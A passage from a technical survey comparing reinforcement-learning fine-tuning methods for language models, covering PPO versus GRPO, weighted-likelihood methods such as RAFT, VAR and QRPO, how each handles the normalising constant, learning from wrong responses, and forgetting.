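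| 2,048 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| 8,192 | 0.78 | 0.90 |

The two methods cross at about 2,170 responses. The formula closely matched the data in the simulated control tasks, where the researchers could measure the true gradient precisely. GRPO's noise also rose with task length. Lengthening the task from 5 actions to 200 raised ν from 144 to 4,032 on one task and from 13 to 533 on a simpler one.

The language models followed the same pattern. The mathematics experiments used a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and up to 4,096 tokens per response. The best version of PPO led GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points at batches of 4 and 16 responses, but GRPO tied or led at batches of 1,024 and above. The terminal agents used a 4-billion-parameter model and up to 64 turns and 65,536 tokens. PPO led by up to 5.9 points at batches of 128 and 512, and the methods were within 0.6 points of each other at 2,048.

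The comparison also depended on how much PPO relied on its critic. When early tokens' advantages depended almost entirely on the critic's predictions, GRPO overtook PPO in six of seven settings as batches grew. With larger values of α, GRPO usually only matched PPO. In the control tasks, PPO did almost exactly as well with λ = 1 as with α = 1.5, so using the critic only as a baseline gave nearly all of the benefit. This fits the finding that λ = 1 worked best in RLHF.

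For the terminal agents, PPO with 128 responses per update matched GRPO with 512 while using 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. Using a quarter of the responses would by itself explain that reduction, so the 91 hours probably leave out pretraining the critic, which took another 16,000 responses. If each of those took as many GPU-hours as a GRPO response, PPO's total would be about 145 hours, still less than half of GRPO's. But at 2,048 responses per update, GRPO achieved the same score as PPO with 18% to 29% less compute.

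The critics in these runs were given reference solutions or hidden tests, which made their task easier than that of most critics. GRPO also used groups of 16 for the terminal agents, so a batch of 128 responses covered only eight tasks, while PPO could use a different task for every response. Smaller groups might have narrowed the gap. Each terminal-agent setting had one training run, so the exact crossover point is uncertain.

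### Conditions that favour each method

REINFORCE with a group baseline is the better starting point for RLHF on chat or summaries, and for mathematics with responses of a few thousand tokens. It suits a project especially well when there is enough compute to sample a thousand or more responses per update, when memory is limited, or when nobody on the team has trained a critic. Clipping is a separate decision, and it matters only when a run reuses its samples for several steps.

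PPO is worth the extra memory when each response takes a lot of compute to generate and the final reward depends on a long series of decisions, as with agents that work over dozens of turns. The case for it is stronger when batches contain a few hundred responses or fewer. PPO also suits tasks that the program cannot restart from the same point, since a group baseline needs several attempts at the same task. In PPO runs of this kind, the critic should be pretrained and given any available reference solutions or tests, and λ should be kept close to 1.

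A developer can test the critic before using it in a run. The developer uses the starting policy to sample several responses to each of a few hundred prompts, trains a critic on some of the prompts, and measures its explained variance within each of the held-out prompts. If the explained variance is zero or below, the group mean is the better baseline for now, and the run can start without the critic.

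## Training by weighted likelihood, and how it obtains the constant

RAFT, compared above, trains on its chosen responses as if they were ordinary supervised examples. It is one of the weighted-likelihood methods, which use rewards only to decide how much each example counts. These methods have the same target π* as the policy gradient, but Z(x) appears in their gradient as a multiplier, so each method needs a way to handle it.

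### Reversing the divergence

The policy gradient lowers KL(π_θ‖π*), whose average runs over the policy's own responses. Weighted likelihood lowers the divergence with its arguments swapped:

KL(π*‖π_θ) = E[log π*(y|x)] − E[log π_θ(y|x)], with y drawn from π*

The first average does not depend on θ, so minimising the divergence means maximising the second, the average log-probability that the policy gives to responses from π*. That would be plain supervised fine-tuning if anyone could sample from π*. Du and colleagues, whose method is called VAR (variational alignment with re-weighting), sample from the reference model instead and count each response π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) times. The formula for π* turns that ratio into exp(r(x,y)/β)/Z(x), so the objective is

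maximise E[(exp(r(x,y)/β)/Z(x)) log π_θ(y|x)], with y drawn from π_ref

Because the training responses come from a frozen model, a developer can generate and score them once, before training starts, and reuse them without importance ratios or clipping. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* also derives a weighted supervised loss, from an objective that balances staying close to the starting model against staying close to the current policy.

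In the three-response example with β = 1, the gradient on the logits is simply π* − π_θ. At the start of training it differs noticeably from the policy gradient:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight exp(r/β)/Z | 0.36 | 0.97 | 2.65 |
| Weighted-likelihood gradient | −0.321 | −0.008 | +0.329 |
| Policy gradient | −0.350 | +0.090 | +0.260 |

The policy gradient raises B's logit because B's reward of 1 is above the average of 0.7. Weighted likelihood lowers it slightly because B's probability under π* is 0.292, below its starting value of 0.3. B's probability still rises to 0.317 on the first step because A's logit falls much further. Both gradients are zero at π*, so a policy flexible enough to reach π* ends up there with either method.

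Weighted likelihood needs the exponential of the reward, although the policy gradient can use the plain reward. On a fixed set of responses, weighted likelihood converges to the data distribution multiplied by the weights. Du and colleagues give the example of two responses that are equally common in the data and have rewards of 100 and 99. Weights proportional to reward would give them probabilities of 0.503 and 0.497, while exponential weights with β = 1 give 0.73 and 0.27. They present the nearly equal probabilities as a weakness of PPO's clipping too, but their calculation is for a method that trains on fixed responses. PPO samples new responses after each round, and with the same penalty, the optimum of its objective is also 0.73 and 0.27.

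The derivation also requires responses sampled from the reference model. If they come from another model μ, the same weights lead to a policy proportional to μ(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) instead of π*, and that policy may be better or worse than π*. This mismatch is common because public datasets, including UltraFeedback, one of the datasets used to test VAR, contain responses from many models.

### Dropping the constant

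Leaving out 1/Z(x) gives the gradient

E[exp(r(x,y)/β) ∇log π_θ(y|x)] = −Z(x) ∇KL(π*‖π_θ)

For a single prompt, Z(x) changes only the size of the gradient step, not the optimum. But all prompts share one network, and where their gradients conflict, those with a larger Z(x) have more influence on its parameters.

With β = 1, adding 3 to every reward for one prompt multiplies Z(x) by e^3, so the prompt counts about 20 times as much in training even though its π* is unchanged. Such offsets can occur because nothing guarantees that a reward model's scores have the same baseline for every prompt.

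Reward-weighted regression, which dates from robotics research in 2007, drops the constant. Advantage-weighted regression (AWR), from 2019, also drops it but first subtracts an estimate V(x) of the average reward, so the weight becomes exp((r(x,y) − V(x))/β). This removes offsets. It doesn't remove Z(x), because β log Z(x) exceeds the average reward by an amount that depends on how the rewards are spread. For rewards of 0 or 1 and β = 0.1, each prompt's gradient carries these factors:

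| Success rate on the prompt | Constant dropped | Average reward subtracted first |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 221 | 200 |
| 10% | 2,204 | 811 |
| 50% | 11,014 | 74 |
| 90% | 19,824 | 2.4 |

Dropping the constant makes the easiest prompt in the table count about 90 times as much as the hardest. If the network had to give both prompts the same distribution, the best compromise would be a mixture of their two targets, with 99% of the weight on the easy prompt's. Subtracting the average reward reverses the order, making the hardest prompt count about 80 times as much as the easiest. A developer would not deliberately choose either weighting. A larger β makes the weights less unequal in both cases.

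Rejection-sampling fine-tuning gives every correct response a weight of 1 and discards the rest by giving them a weight of 0. It is the limit of the middle column as β approaches zero, and each prompt counts in proportion to its success rate. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) also derives this result, showing that such training minimises the swapped divergence weighted by the model's accuracy. It describes this weighting as a bias towards easier questions.

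### Estimating the constant from several responses

The direct remedy is to sample k responses to each prompt from the reference model and estimate Z(x) by the average of exp(r_j/β). The weights on the k responses then become

w_i = exp(r_i/β) / Σ_j exp(r_j/β)

This is a softmax over rewards. The weights for every prompt add up to one, so no prompt dominates, and offsets cancel.

The estimate is noisy, though, and the noise leaves a bias. A high-reward response raises the denominator of its own weight, so it gets less credit than it should. With k = 1 the weight is always 1, and the policy just imitates the reference model. In the three-response example with β = 1, training to convergence on many groups of k responses leads to these probabilities:

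| k | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.355 | 0.342 | 0.304 |
| 4 | 0.262 | 0.338 | 0.401 |
| Unlimited (π*) | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 |

With few responses per prompt, the training behaves as if β were larger than its nominal value, and using more prompts would not fix this. The bias is small in this example, where the weights differ by a factor of seven at most. In the earlier case, the reference model writes the response that π* favours only once in a million tries, so almost every group would miss it and the policy would converge to something close to the reference model.

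A small β causes a different problem by concentrating nearly all of the update on one response. Suppose rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one, β = 0.1 and k = 8. The best reward beats the second best by about 0.57 on average, and a gap of that size gives the best response about 300 times the weight of the second best. The other seven responses then contribute little except the information that they were worse.

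### Keeping only the best response

RAFT is the limiting case of this weighting. It gives the best of k responses a weight of 1 and the others a weight of 0, so it needs neither β nor Z(x), and every prompt counts equally. Only k determines how far the policy moves. In the example, training to convergence on the best of two responses gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.25, 0.39 and 0.36. With the best of four, the probabilities are 0.06, 0.35 and 0.59.

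Many developers repeat the procedure, sampling each round from the policy that the last round produced. If the policy fits its data exactly, two rounds with k = 4 are equivalent to picking the best of 16, which gives C a probability of 97%. A third round would be equivalent to picking the best of 64. The procedure has no fixed target for the policy to settle at, so the developer has to choose when to stop.

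### VAR's estimate from other prompts' responses

Sampling several responses to every prompt takes compute that a dataset with one response per prompt would save. VAR tries to avoid it by borrowing. For a batch of B prompts, each with one response, Du and colleagues estimate the constant for prompt x_i by scoring all B responses as if they were answers to x_i:

Ẑ(x_i) = (1/B) Σ_j exp(r(x_i,y_j)/β) π_ref(y_j|x_i)

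They use B = 8. The program can compute the rewards in advance for each fixed batch and store them.

The last factor, π_ref(y_j|x_i), should not appear in an average over responses sampled from π_ref(·|x_i), because likely responses already turn up more often in the sample. It belongs there only if the responses are a uniform sample from all possible texts, which Du and colleagues assume for a large enough batch. (A uniform sample would also need a multiplier for the number of possible texts, but that would be the same for every prompt and act like a change in the learning rate.) Eight fluent answers to eight questions are far from a uniform sample, which would consist almost entirely of gibberish.

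The factor may have a serious effect on the weights. What follows is an inference from the published formulas, not a result that Du and colleagues report. Suppose every response has 100 tokens, and the reference model gives the tokens of y_i an average probability of 0.5 after its own prompt, but gives the tokens of an unrelated answer only 0.4. Then π_ref(y_i|x_i) is (0.5/0.4)^100, or about 5 billion, times as large as the factor on any other term. For an unrelated answer to matter, its reward as an answer to x_i would have to be higher than that of the real answer by 22β. So the response's own term makes up practically the whole sum, and its weight becomes

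exp(r(x_i,y_i)/β) / Ẑ(x_i) ≈ B / π_ref(y_i|x_i)

The reward has cancelled, and the remaining weight favours responses to which the reference model gives low probability, especially long ones. If that model gives each token a probability of 0.5, a 100-token response would count about 10^15 times as much as a 50-token one.

In *Simplify RLHF as Reward-Weighted SFT*, an earlier version of the same paper, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) put π_ref(y_i|x_i) in the numerator as well and did not divide by B. The same cancellation then makes the weight approximately 1, so training is approximately ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the dataset's responses.

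The inference depends on the responses having similar lengths. If the batch contains a much shorter answer to another question, that answer's term may be the largest, since a ten-token text is usually far more probable than a hundred-token one. The weight of y_i then still depends on its reward, but Ẑ(x_i) mostly measures how likely the model is to write the short, irrelevant answer, and is no better an estimate of Z(x_i).

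The program used in the experiments may also work differently, since weights of 10^15 and above would let one response dominate its batch, yet Du and colleagues report smooth training. Averaging log-probabilities over tokens, for instance, would avoid such large weights. Even then, the real answer's reward could still mostly cancel, because off-topic answers presumably earn low rewards. If the real answer's reward is higher than those of the seven others by 5β, its own term makes up 95% of the sum.

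The published tests don't establish that the method estimates Z(x) accurately, or that its gains depend on doing so. The average benchmark score was 67.5 with batches of two, 68.3 with four and 68.4 with eight, and it was 68.3 when Du and colleagues estimated the constant from eight fresh samples from the reference model. If the method depended on an accurate Z(x), the score should drop more with batches of two. Du and colleagues take the falling variance of Ẑ(x) in larger batches as evidence that the estimate is reliable, but an average whose terms all contain a tiny probability has a small variance whether or not it is accurate. The tables of reward scores and benchmark results also don't include supervised fine-tuning on the same responses, so the improvement could come largely from imitating good data. Sampling several responses per prompt and using softmax weights would avoid the need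 to estimate Z(x).

### Cancelling the constant between two responses

Direct preference optimization (DPO) never estimates Z(x). In the earlier formula for the reward in terms of π*, the constant appears only in the added term β log Z(x), which is the same for every response to a prompt. Subtracting one reward from another removes it:

r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) = β log(π*(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π*(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))

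In the example, π* multiplies C's probability by 2.65 and B's by 0.97. The logarithms of those factors differ by exactly 1, the difference between the two rewards, and computing it doesn't require knowing Z.

The Bradley–Terry model of preferences also contains only a difference between rewards. DPO puts the policy in place of π* on the right-hand side, calls the result m, and minimises −log σ(m) over labelled pairs, so the policy itself plays the part of the reward model. A gradient step moves the parameters in the direction

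β σ(−m) (∇log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l|x))

The preferred response gets a positive multiplier, and the rejected response gets a negative one of the same magnitude. This magnitude shrinks as the policy learns to separate the pair.

A label records which response was better but not by how much. REBEL, a method from 2024, also uses how much better it was, by fitting m to the difference in rewards with a squared error. Both methods still use only the difference between the two responses. Matrenok and colleagues object that both responses in a pair may be better than anything the policy currently writes, yet the update still lowers the probability of one of them. Training can even lower both probabilities while widening the gap between them. The lost probability goes to responses outside the dataset, about which the dataset gives no information.

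KTO learns from single responses labelled good or bad. It drops the constant from the reward formula and optimises a different objective, based on a psychological theory of how people value gains and losses. There are therefore no grounds for saying that it trains the model towards π*.

### Choosing rewards whose constant is known

The sum Z(x) depends on the texts only through the distribution of their rewards under the reference model. Matrenok and colleagues point out that anyone who knew this distribution could calculate the constant directly. For example, if the rewards for a prompt were normally distributed with mean m and variance s², then β log Z(x) would be m + s²/(2β). But real rewards may follow any distribution, and a wrong assumption about the upper tail would cause large errors.

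Their method, quantile reward policy optimization (QRPO), changes the rewards so that the distribution is known. It replaces each reward by its quantile, the share of the reference model's responses to that prompt whose reward is no higher. If the original rewards are continuous, the quantiles of the reference model's own responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the prompt or reward model. The constant is then the same for every prompt:

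Z = ∫₀¹ exp(u/β) du = β(exp(1/β) − 1)

At β = 0.1, Z is 2,203 and β log Z is 0.77. QRPO uses a squared error to fit β log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) to the response's quantile minus 0.77. The policy should therefore make a response better than all of the reference model's ten times as likely as it was under the reference model, and a median response about one-fifteenth as likely. A response at the 77th percentile should keep its probability.

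The quantile still has to be estimated from samples, but it is far easier to estimate than Z(x). The estimate is an average of yes-or-no comparisons, and its expected value is correct even with a single comparison. Because the quantile enters the regression target linearly, its errors tend to cancel during training, whereas errors in an estimate of Z(x) don't cancel because it enters through a logarithm. Matrenok and colleagues used between 1 and 20 reference responses per prompt. When the training responses came from the reference model itself, using more reference responses gave steadily better results. When the training responses came from a stronger model, one or three reference responses were enough, presumably because nearly all of the stronger model's responses beat the reference model's.

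QRPO obtains its simple constant by changing the target π*. The new target doesn't distinguish a response slightly better than everything the reference model writes from one that is vastly better, because both have a quantile of 1. Matrenok and colleagues describe this target as close to picking the best of 1/β + 1 responses, or eleven at β = 0.1. Using quantiles also makes β comparable between tasks, since every reward has the same scale.

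The formula doesn't hold for right-or-wrong rewards, because their quantiles are not evenly spread. On a prompt with success rate p, wrong answers have a quantile of 1 − p and right ones a quantile of 1, so the constant again depends on p and has to be estimated for each prompt. The paper gives a version of the formula for this case. Its programming experiment used the share of tests passed as the reward, which takes enough different values to count as continuous. Starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that passed 20.9% of tests on average, QRPO reached 32.7%, DPO 30.2% and REBEL 26.1%, each with an uncertainty of one to two points. QRPO's lead over DPO is small, and was reported by the team that designed QRPO.

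### Learning the constant

Another option is to treat log Z(x) as one more unknown and train it alongside the policy. Trajectory balance, a loss from research on generative flow networks (models trained to sample objects in proportion to a reward), becomes in this setting

(log Z_φ(x) + log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − r(x,y)/β)²

where Z_φ(x) is a trainable estimate of the constant. If the loss is zero for every response, the policy must equal π* and Z_φ(x) must equal Z(x), because the policy's probabilities add up to one and no other constant would allow that. FlowRL, a 2025 method for reasoning models, uses a loss of this kind with a small network that predicts the constant from the prompt. DRO, from 2024, learns it jointly with the policy from existing data. Matrenok and colleagues consider that a step back towards the complexity of PPO, since there are again two things to train and each depends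 on the other.

The similarity to PPO goes further than that. For a given policy, the best value of β log Z_φ(x) is the average shaped reward on the training responses. If those responses are fresh samples from the policy, the loss has the gradient

−(2/β) E[(s_θ(x,y) − β log Z_φ(x)) ∇log π_θ(y|x)]

with s_θ the shaped reward as before. Descending it is the policy gradient with β log Z_φ(x) as the baseline, so an error in the learned constant adds noise but no bias. On stored responses, such an error shifts the optimum, as in the earlier regression example.

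### Which of these are weighted likelihood

In the strict sense, weighted likelihood multiplies each response's log-probability by a weight that is never negative and grows with the reward. Only some of these methods qualify:

| Method | What it does with Z(x) | Multiplier on ∇log π_θ(y\|x) | Weighted likelihood? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-weighted regression | Drops it | exp(r/β) | Yes |
| AWR | Drops it after subtracting V(x) | exp((r − V)/β) | Yes |
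| Softmax weights | Estimates it from k responses | exp(r_i/β)/Σ_j exp(r_j/β) | Yes |
| RAFT | Doesn't need it | 1 for the best response, 0 for the rest | Yes |
| VAR | Estimates it from the batch | exp(r/β)/Ẑ | Yes |
| DPO, REBEL | Cancels it within a pair | Opposite signs for the two responses | No |
| QRPO | Knows it in advance | Regression error, either sign | No |
| Trajectory balance, FlowRL, DRO | Learns it | Regression error, either sign | No |

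(VAR's weights are non-negative by construction. If its estimate behaves as the formulas suggest, they may fail to grow with the reward.)

Du and colleagues consider negative multipliers a source of instability. With a fixed negative weight on a stored response, the program can lower the loss without limit by driving that response's probability towards zero. This is true of a weighted log-likelihood, but the argument applies less broadly than they suggest. The squared losses in the last two rows of the table have a minimum, and DPO's loss cannot fall below zero, although it keeps decreasing as the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities widens. REINFORCE also has negative advantages, but it draws new samples from the current model, so a response that has become very unlikely stops appearing and its probability is no longer pushed down.

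Weighted likelihood has no negative multipliers, so an update on a bad response still raises that response's probability, though by less than an update on a good response raises the good one's. The bad response becomes less likely only when updates on better responses take probability away from it.

### The link to the policy gradient

Suppose now that the k responses come from the current policy instead of a frozen model, and that the rewards differ by much less than β. Then exp((r_i − mean)/β) is approximately 1 + (r_i − mean)/β, these terms add up to k, and the softmax weight is

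w_i ≈ 1/k + (r_i − mean)/(kβ)

The 1/k term gives every response the same weight, and ∇log π_θ averages to zero over fresh samples, so this term adds only noise to the gradient. The remaining term is the Dr. GRPO advantage, averaged over the group and divided by β. Softmax-weighted likelihood on fresh samples is therefore approximately a policy gradient with a group baseline, and β becomes part of the step size.

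The three-response example shows the two gradients converging. Multiplied by β so that the scales match, the weighted-likelihood gradient at the start of training is:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 10 | −0.352 | +0.082 | +0.271 |
| β = 1 | −0.321 | −0.008 | +0.329 |
| β = 0.1 | −0.050 | −0.030 | +0.080 |
| Policy gradient (any β) | −0.350 | +0.090 | +0.260 |

At β = 10 the two nearly agree. At β = 0.1 the gradient is much smaller on this scale and pushes B down along with A, because only the best response still counts.

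Subtracting 1/k from each weight removes the noise without changing the expected update, but it makes the weights of the worse responses negative, so the method is no longer strictly weighted likelihood. When all responses in a group have equal rewards, Dr. GRPO gives each an advantage of zero and makes no update, while training with softmax weights makes the policy imitate its own samples.

With stored responses, the 1/k part is ordinary supervised training on the reference model's output, which keeps the policy close to that model. Subtracting it from an offline run would remove this restraint on the policy's drift.

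There is also an exact result, which holds for any β. When the responses come from the current policy, the weighted-likelihood gradient with the true constant is

E[exp(r/β) ∇log π_θ(y|x)] / E[exp(r/β)] = ∇log E[exp(r/β)]

so the update climbs β log E[exp(r/β)] instead of the average reward. For large β this quantity is close to the average reward plus the variance of the reward divided by 2β, and as β approaches zero it approaches the highest reward the policy can obtain. It favours gambles. With β = 1, a policy that always earns 1 scores 1, while one that earns 0 or 2 with equal probability scores 1.43.

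For right-or-wrong rewards and a small β, Z(x) = E[exp(r/β)] is nearly proportional to the success rate p, so the update increases log p. Without the division by Z(x), the update would follow the gradient of p, which is plain REINFORCE. The division multiplies each prompt's gradient by 1/p, so a prompt with a 5% success rate gets 20 times the weight it would have under REINFORCE, and a nearly solved prompt gets almost no boost. GRPO's division by the standard deviation boosts both. Estimating Z(x) from k samples limits the effect, because a group with one correct response out of eight can gain at most a factor of eight, and a group with none gains nothing.

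## Choosing between policy gradients and weighted likelihood

With fresh responses and a large β, weighted likelihood and the policy gradient make nearly the same updates, so the choice between them matters little. It matters more when β is small, when the responses are stored ones or come from another model, or when many of the policy's responses are wrong.

### How few responses carry the weight

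Exponential weights grow so quickly that a handful of responses can dominate training. Statisticians measure this with the effective sample share, which is the squared average of the weights divided by the average of their squares. It equals 1 when all n responses have equal weight and 1/n when a single response has all the weight.

Suppose that the rewards of the reference model's responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With weights w = exp(r/β), the average reward cancels and the share is

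(E[w])² / E[w²] = exp(−σ²/β²)

Weighting also raises the average reward by σ²/β without changing the spread, so half of the total weight is on responses at least σ/β standard deviations above the unweighted average.

| β | Effective share | Half of the weight falls on the top |
|---|---|---|
| 2σ | 78% | 31% |
| σ | 37% | 16% |
| σ/2 | 1.8% | 2.3% |
| σ/3 | 0.012% | 0.13% |

At β = σ/2, 10,000 scored responses are equivalent to about 180 equally weighted ones, and at β = σ/3 to about one. The few responses with large weights are also the ones that the reward model is most likely to have overrated.

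Rewards enter the policy gradient linearly, through the advantages. The same measure applied to the size of the advantages gives 2/π, or 64%, at the start of training for any β. The drawback is that the policy gradient takes many small steps, each with newly sampled responses.

Weighted likelihood can also move in smaller steps by resetting the reference model between rounds, as described earlier. Four rounds at 4β replace one round at β. When β = σ/2, each of the four rounds has an effective share of 78%, compared with 1.8% for the single round. But the developer has to generate new responses between rounds, which gives up the main convenience of stored data.

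With right-or-wrong rewards, the effective share falls only to the success rate as β shrinks. If the policy solves a prompt 20% of the time, 20% of its responses to that prompt still contribute to training.

### What wrong responses add

Weighted likelihood never directly lowers the probability of a bad response. This keeps its loss bounded on stored data, as the previous section explained, but it discards whatever the model could have learned from bad responses.

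Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, measured how much this costs in mathematics. They trained two models with four responses per prompt and tuned the settings of every method. These are average accuracies on three benchmarks, in percent:

| Method | Trains on | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | Correct responses | 52.3 | 25.9 |
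| RAFT++ | Correct responses | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE, rewards of +1 and −1 | All responses | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | All responses | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | All responses | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Reinforce-Rej | Groups with mixed results | 56.4 | 28.5 |

RAFT++ adds PPO's importance ratio and clipping to RAFT, and it came within a point of GRPO on both models. RAFT with the ratio but no clipping did worse than plain RAFT. Ahmadian and colleagues had found clipping unnecessary, but these runs took more than one gradient step per batch, and a rare, very large ratio can then harm training.

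REINFORCE used more of the data than RAFT++ but did worse. Xiong and colleagues traced this mostly to prompts on which all four answers were wrong. Training on raw rewards lowers the probability of all four, whereas GRPO gives them advantages of zero. Reinforce-Rej drops these prompts, along with those whose answers were all correct, and it matched GRPO. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards made little difference.

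RAFT also learned faster than GRPO for the first 100 to 200 iterations. Its entropy then fell quickly and GRPO overtook it.

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, went further and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on only its correct or only its wrong responses to 7,500 mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved at least once:

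| Method | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct responses only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong responses only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Weighted REINFORCE | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Training on wrong responses alone nearly matched PPO and GRPO on a single attempt and kept the starting model's success rate over many attempts. Training on correct responses alone lost 5.7 points on MATH with 256 attempts. AIME has 30 problems, so each 3.3-point difference in its last column is one problem. Weighted REINFORCE gives correct responses a reward of 0.1 and wrong ones −1.

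Zhu and colleagues explain the result by following the probability from token to token. Suppose that the policy can take two valid next steps, a wrong one or a nonsensical one. A single update of size 1 on the logits has these effects:

| Next step | Before | After rewarding valid step 1 | After penalising the wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong step | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Valid step 1 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
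| Valid step 2 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Nonsense | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

When two steps are valid, rewarding one takes probability from the other. Penalising a wrong step instead spreads probability over all the alternatives, in proportion to their current probabilities. The penalty also has little effect on predictable words in a wrong response. If a token had a probability of 0.99, the gradient on its logit has a magnitude of only 0.01.

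That account describes single updates, but averaged over fresh samples, training on correct responses and training on wrong responses have exactly the same gradient, because raising the probability of being right is the same as lowering the probability of being wrong. With rewards of 1 and 0, training on correct responses is REINFORCE with a baseline of 0. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) also makes this point about RAFT. Training on wrong responses is REINFORCE with a baseline of 1. Weighted REINFORCE has a baseline of 0.91, and rewards of +1 and −1 amount to a baseline of 0.5.

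The measured differences must therefore come from noise, the size of the updates and the reuse of samples (Zhu's team took four steps on each batch). A baseline works best near the policy's success rate. For a model that already solves most of its problems, a baseline of 1 or 0.91 is much closer to that rate than 0 is. On a problem the model always solves, training on correct responses makes random updates that can gradually narrow the policy to a few solutions, while training on wrong responses makes no updates. The success rate of the weaker Llama model in Xiong's experiments was probably closer to 0 than to 0.5, which would explain why RAFT++ beat REINFORCE there.

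On this reading, training only on wrong responses should be the noisier option on hard tasks, where the policy usually fails. This is an inference from the formulas, but Zhu and colleagues do recommend their method for models with strong prior knowledge, such as Qwen. A group baseline adapts to each prompt's success rate, which removes the need to choose which responses to train on. The experiments by Carrino and colleagues also fit this pattern. On their 1.5-billion-parameter model, RAFT averaged 36.0% on English mathematics, between REINFORCE with raw rewards and the version with relative rewards.

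### Wrong responses in stored data

The policy gradient and the weighted-likelihood gradient agree only on fresh samples from the policy itself. On stored data, dropping the bad responses discards information. In the programming experiment by Matrenok and colleagues, the average share of tests passed fell by about two percentage points after supervised training on correct solutions alone, but rose after DPO, which also uses worse solutions.

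A model learns more from some wrong responses than from others. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) reports a critical phase of training in which one more negative example can improve accuracy ten times as much as one more positive example, and it emphasizes near misses. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) trains a separate model to write wrong answers with plausible reasoning. A policy's own mistakes already tend to be plausible, so a policy-gradient run gets such examples without extra work.

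A response with a wrong final answer can also contain correct steps. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate 19,000 responses from the reasoning model R1, all of which ended in wrong answers. The resulting model beat Qwen's own instruction-tuned version by about 32 points on AIME 2024 and trailed a model trained on correct responses by only 5 to 10%. Much of the gain probably came from copying the long, self-correcting style of a far stronger model. Still, the result is evidence against both discarding such responses and penalising every token in them.

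### Fresh responses and forgetting

Researchers in robotics and control have known since 2011 that a learner can do better by practising on its own attempts than by learning from stored demonstrations, even if the same expert corrects the attempts and provides the demonstrations. A newer argument for training language models on fresh responses is that it damages their existing skills less.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, with either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO without a KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared those that performed equally well on the new task, using general tests of knowledge, instruction following and coding to measure how much each had forgotten. GRPO left the old skills almost unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning weakened them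 as performance on the new task improved, most sharply when that task was mathematics.

GRPO differs from supervised training in two ways, since it uses fresh responses and it penalises wrong ones. To separate the two, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry questions:

| | The policy's own fresh responses | Responses from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and wrong | GRPO: little forgetting | SimPO: more forgetting |
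| Correct only | REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0: little forgetting | Supervised training: more forgetting |

(SimPO is similar to DPO but needs no reference model.) The source of the responses decided the outcome, and the wrong responses made little difference, as the equal gradients above would suggest. This result contradicts a 2025 paper by Lai and colleagues, which also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting but attributed this to the negative examples.

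Forgetting closely followed KL(π_ref‖π_θ), measured on prompts from the new task. A curve fitted to this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in the language models. In the image experiment, the divergence with its arguments swapped explained 93%, and measures of how far the network's weights had moved explained at most 58%. A developer can therefore use KL(π_ref‖π_θ) as a warning of lost skills without testing every skill.

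The image experiment also shows that supervised training does not have to cause more forgetting than reinforcement learning. The network had to label a digit as even or odd by naming any digit of the same parity, so many answers were equally correct. When Shenfeld and colleagues chose the labels closest to what the network already tended to answer, it forgot less with supervised training than with reinforcement learning. Supervised training on the output of a model already trained with reinforcement learning matched that model's results.

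Weighted likelihood can exploit this. If the reference model writes the responses and the developer keeps every correct one, the target is the reference model restricted to correct answers. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that this is the always-correct policy with the smallest KL(π_θ‖π_ref). They also offer a proof that policy gradients converge to the same policy, but it assumes that every round fits the reweighted responses completely, which describes repeated RAFT better than REINFORCE. In the earlier example, two equally good answers have probabilities of 40% and 20%, and a single wrong answer has the rest. The closest always-correct policy keeps the 2-to-1 ratio between the good answers, but small, exact gradient steps on the logits widen it to about 8 to 1 by the time accuracy reaches 99%.

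Training on responses from other models can make a model worse at some tasks. Du and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with VAR on UltraFeedback, whose responses come from many models. Its score on school mathematics fell from 86.1% to 74.3%, and DPO lowered it about as much, although both methods improved results on a set of difficult reasoning tasks. In Carrino and colleagues' comparison, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average on English mathematics by about five points, while RAFT, which trains on the model's own answers, raised it by about three.

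Unlike fresh samples, responses from elsewhere may contain things the policy would never write, as in the imitation of R1. If a policy never solves a problem, it gets no useful reward from its own attempts, and a stored solution may be the only way to start learning. Some forgetting may then be acceptable. Shenfeld and colleagues didn't test very large models or methods that sample continuously but train on slightly old responses, so it is uncertain how well the pattern holds for the largest asynchronous runs.

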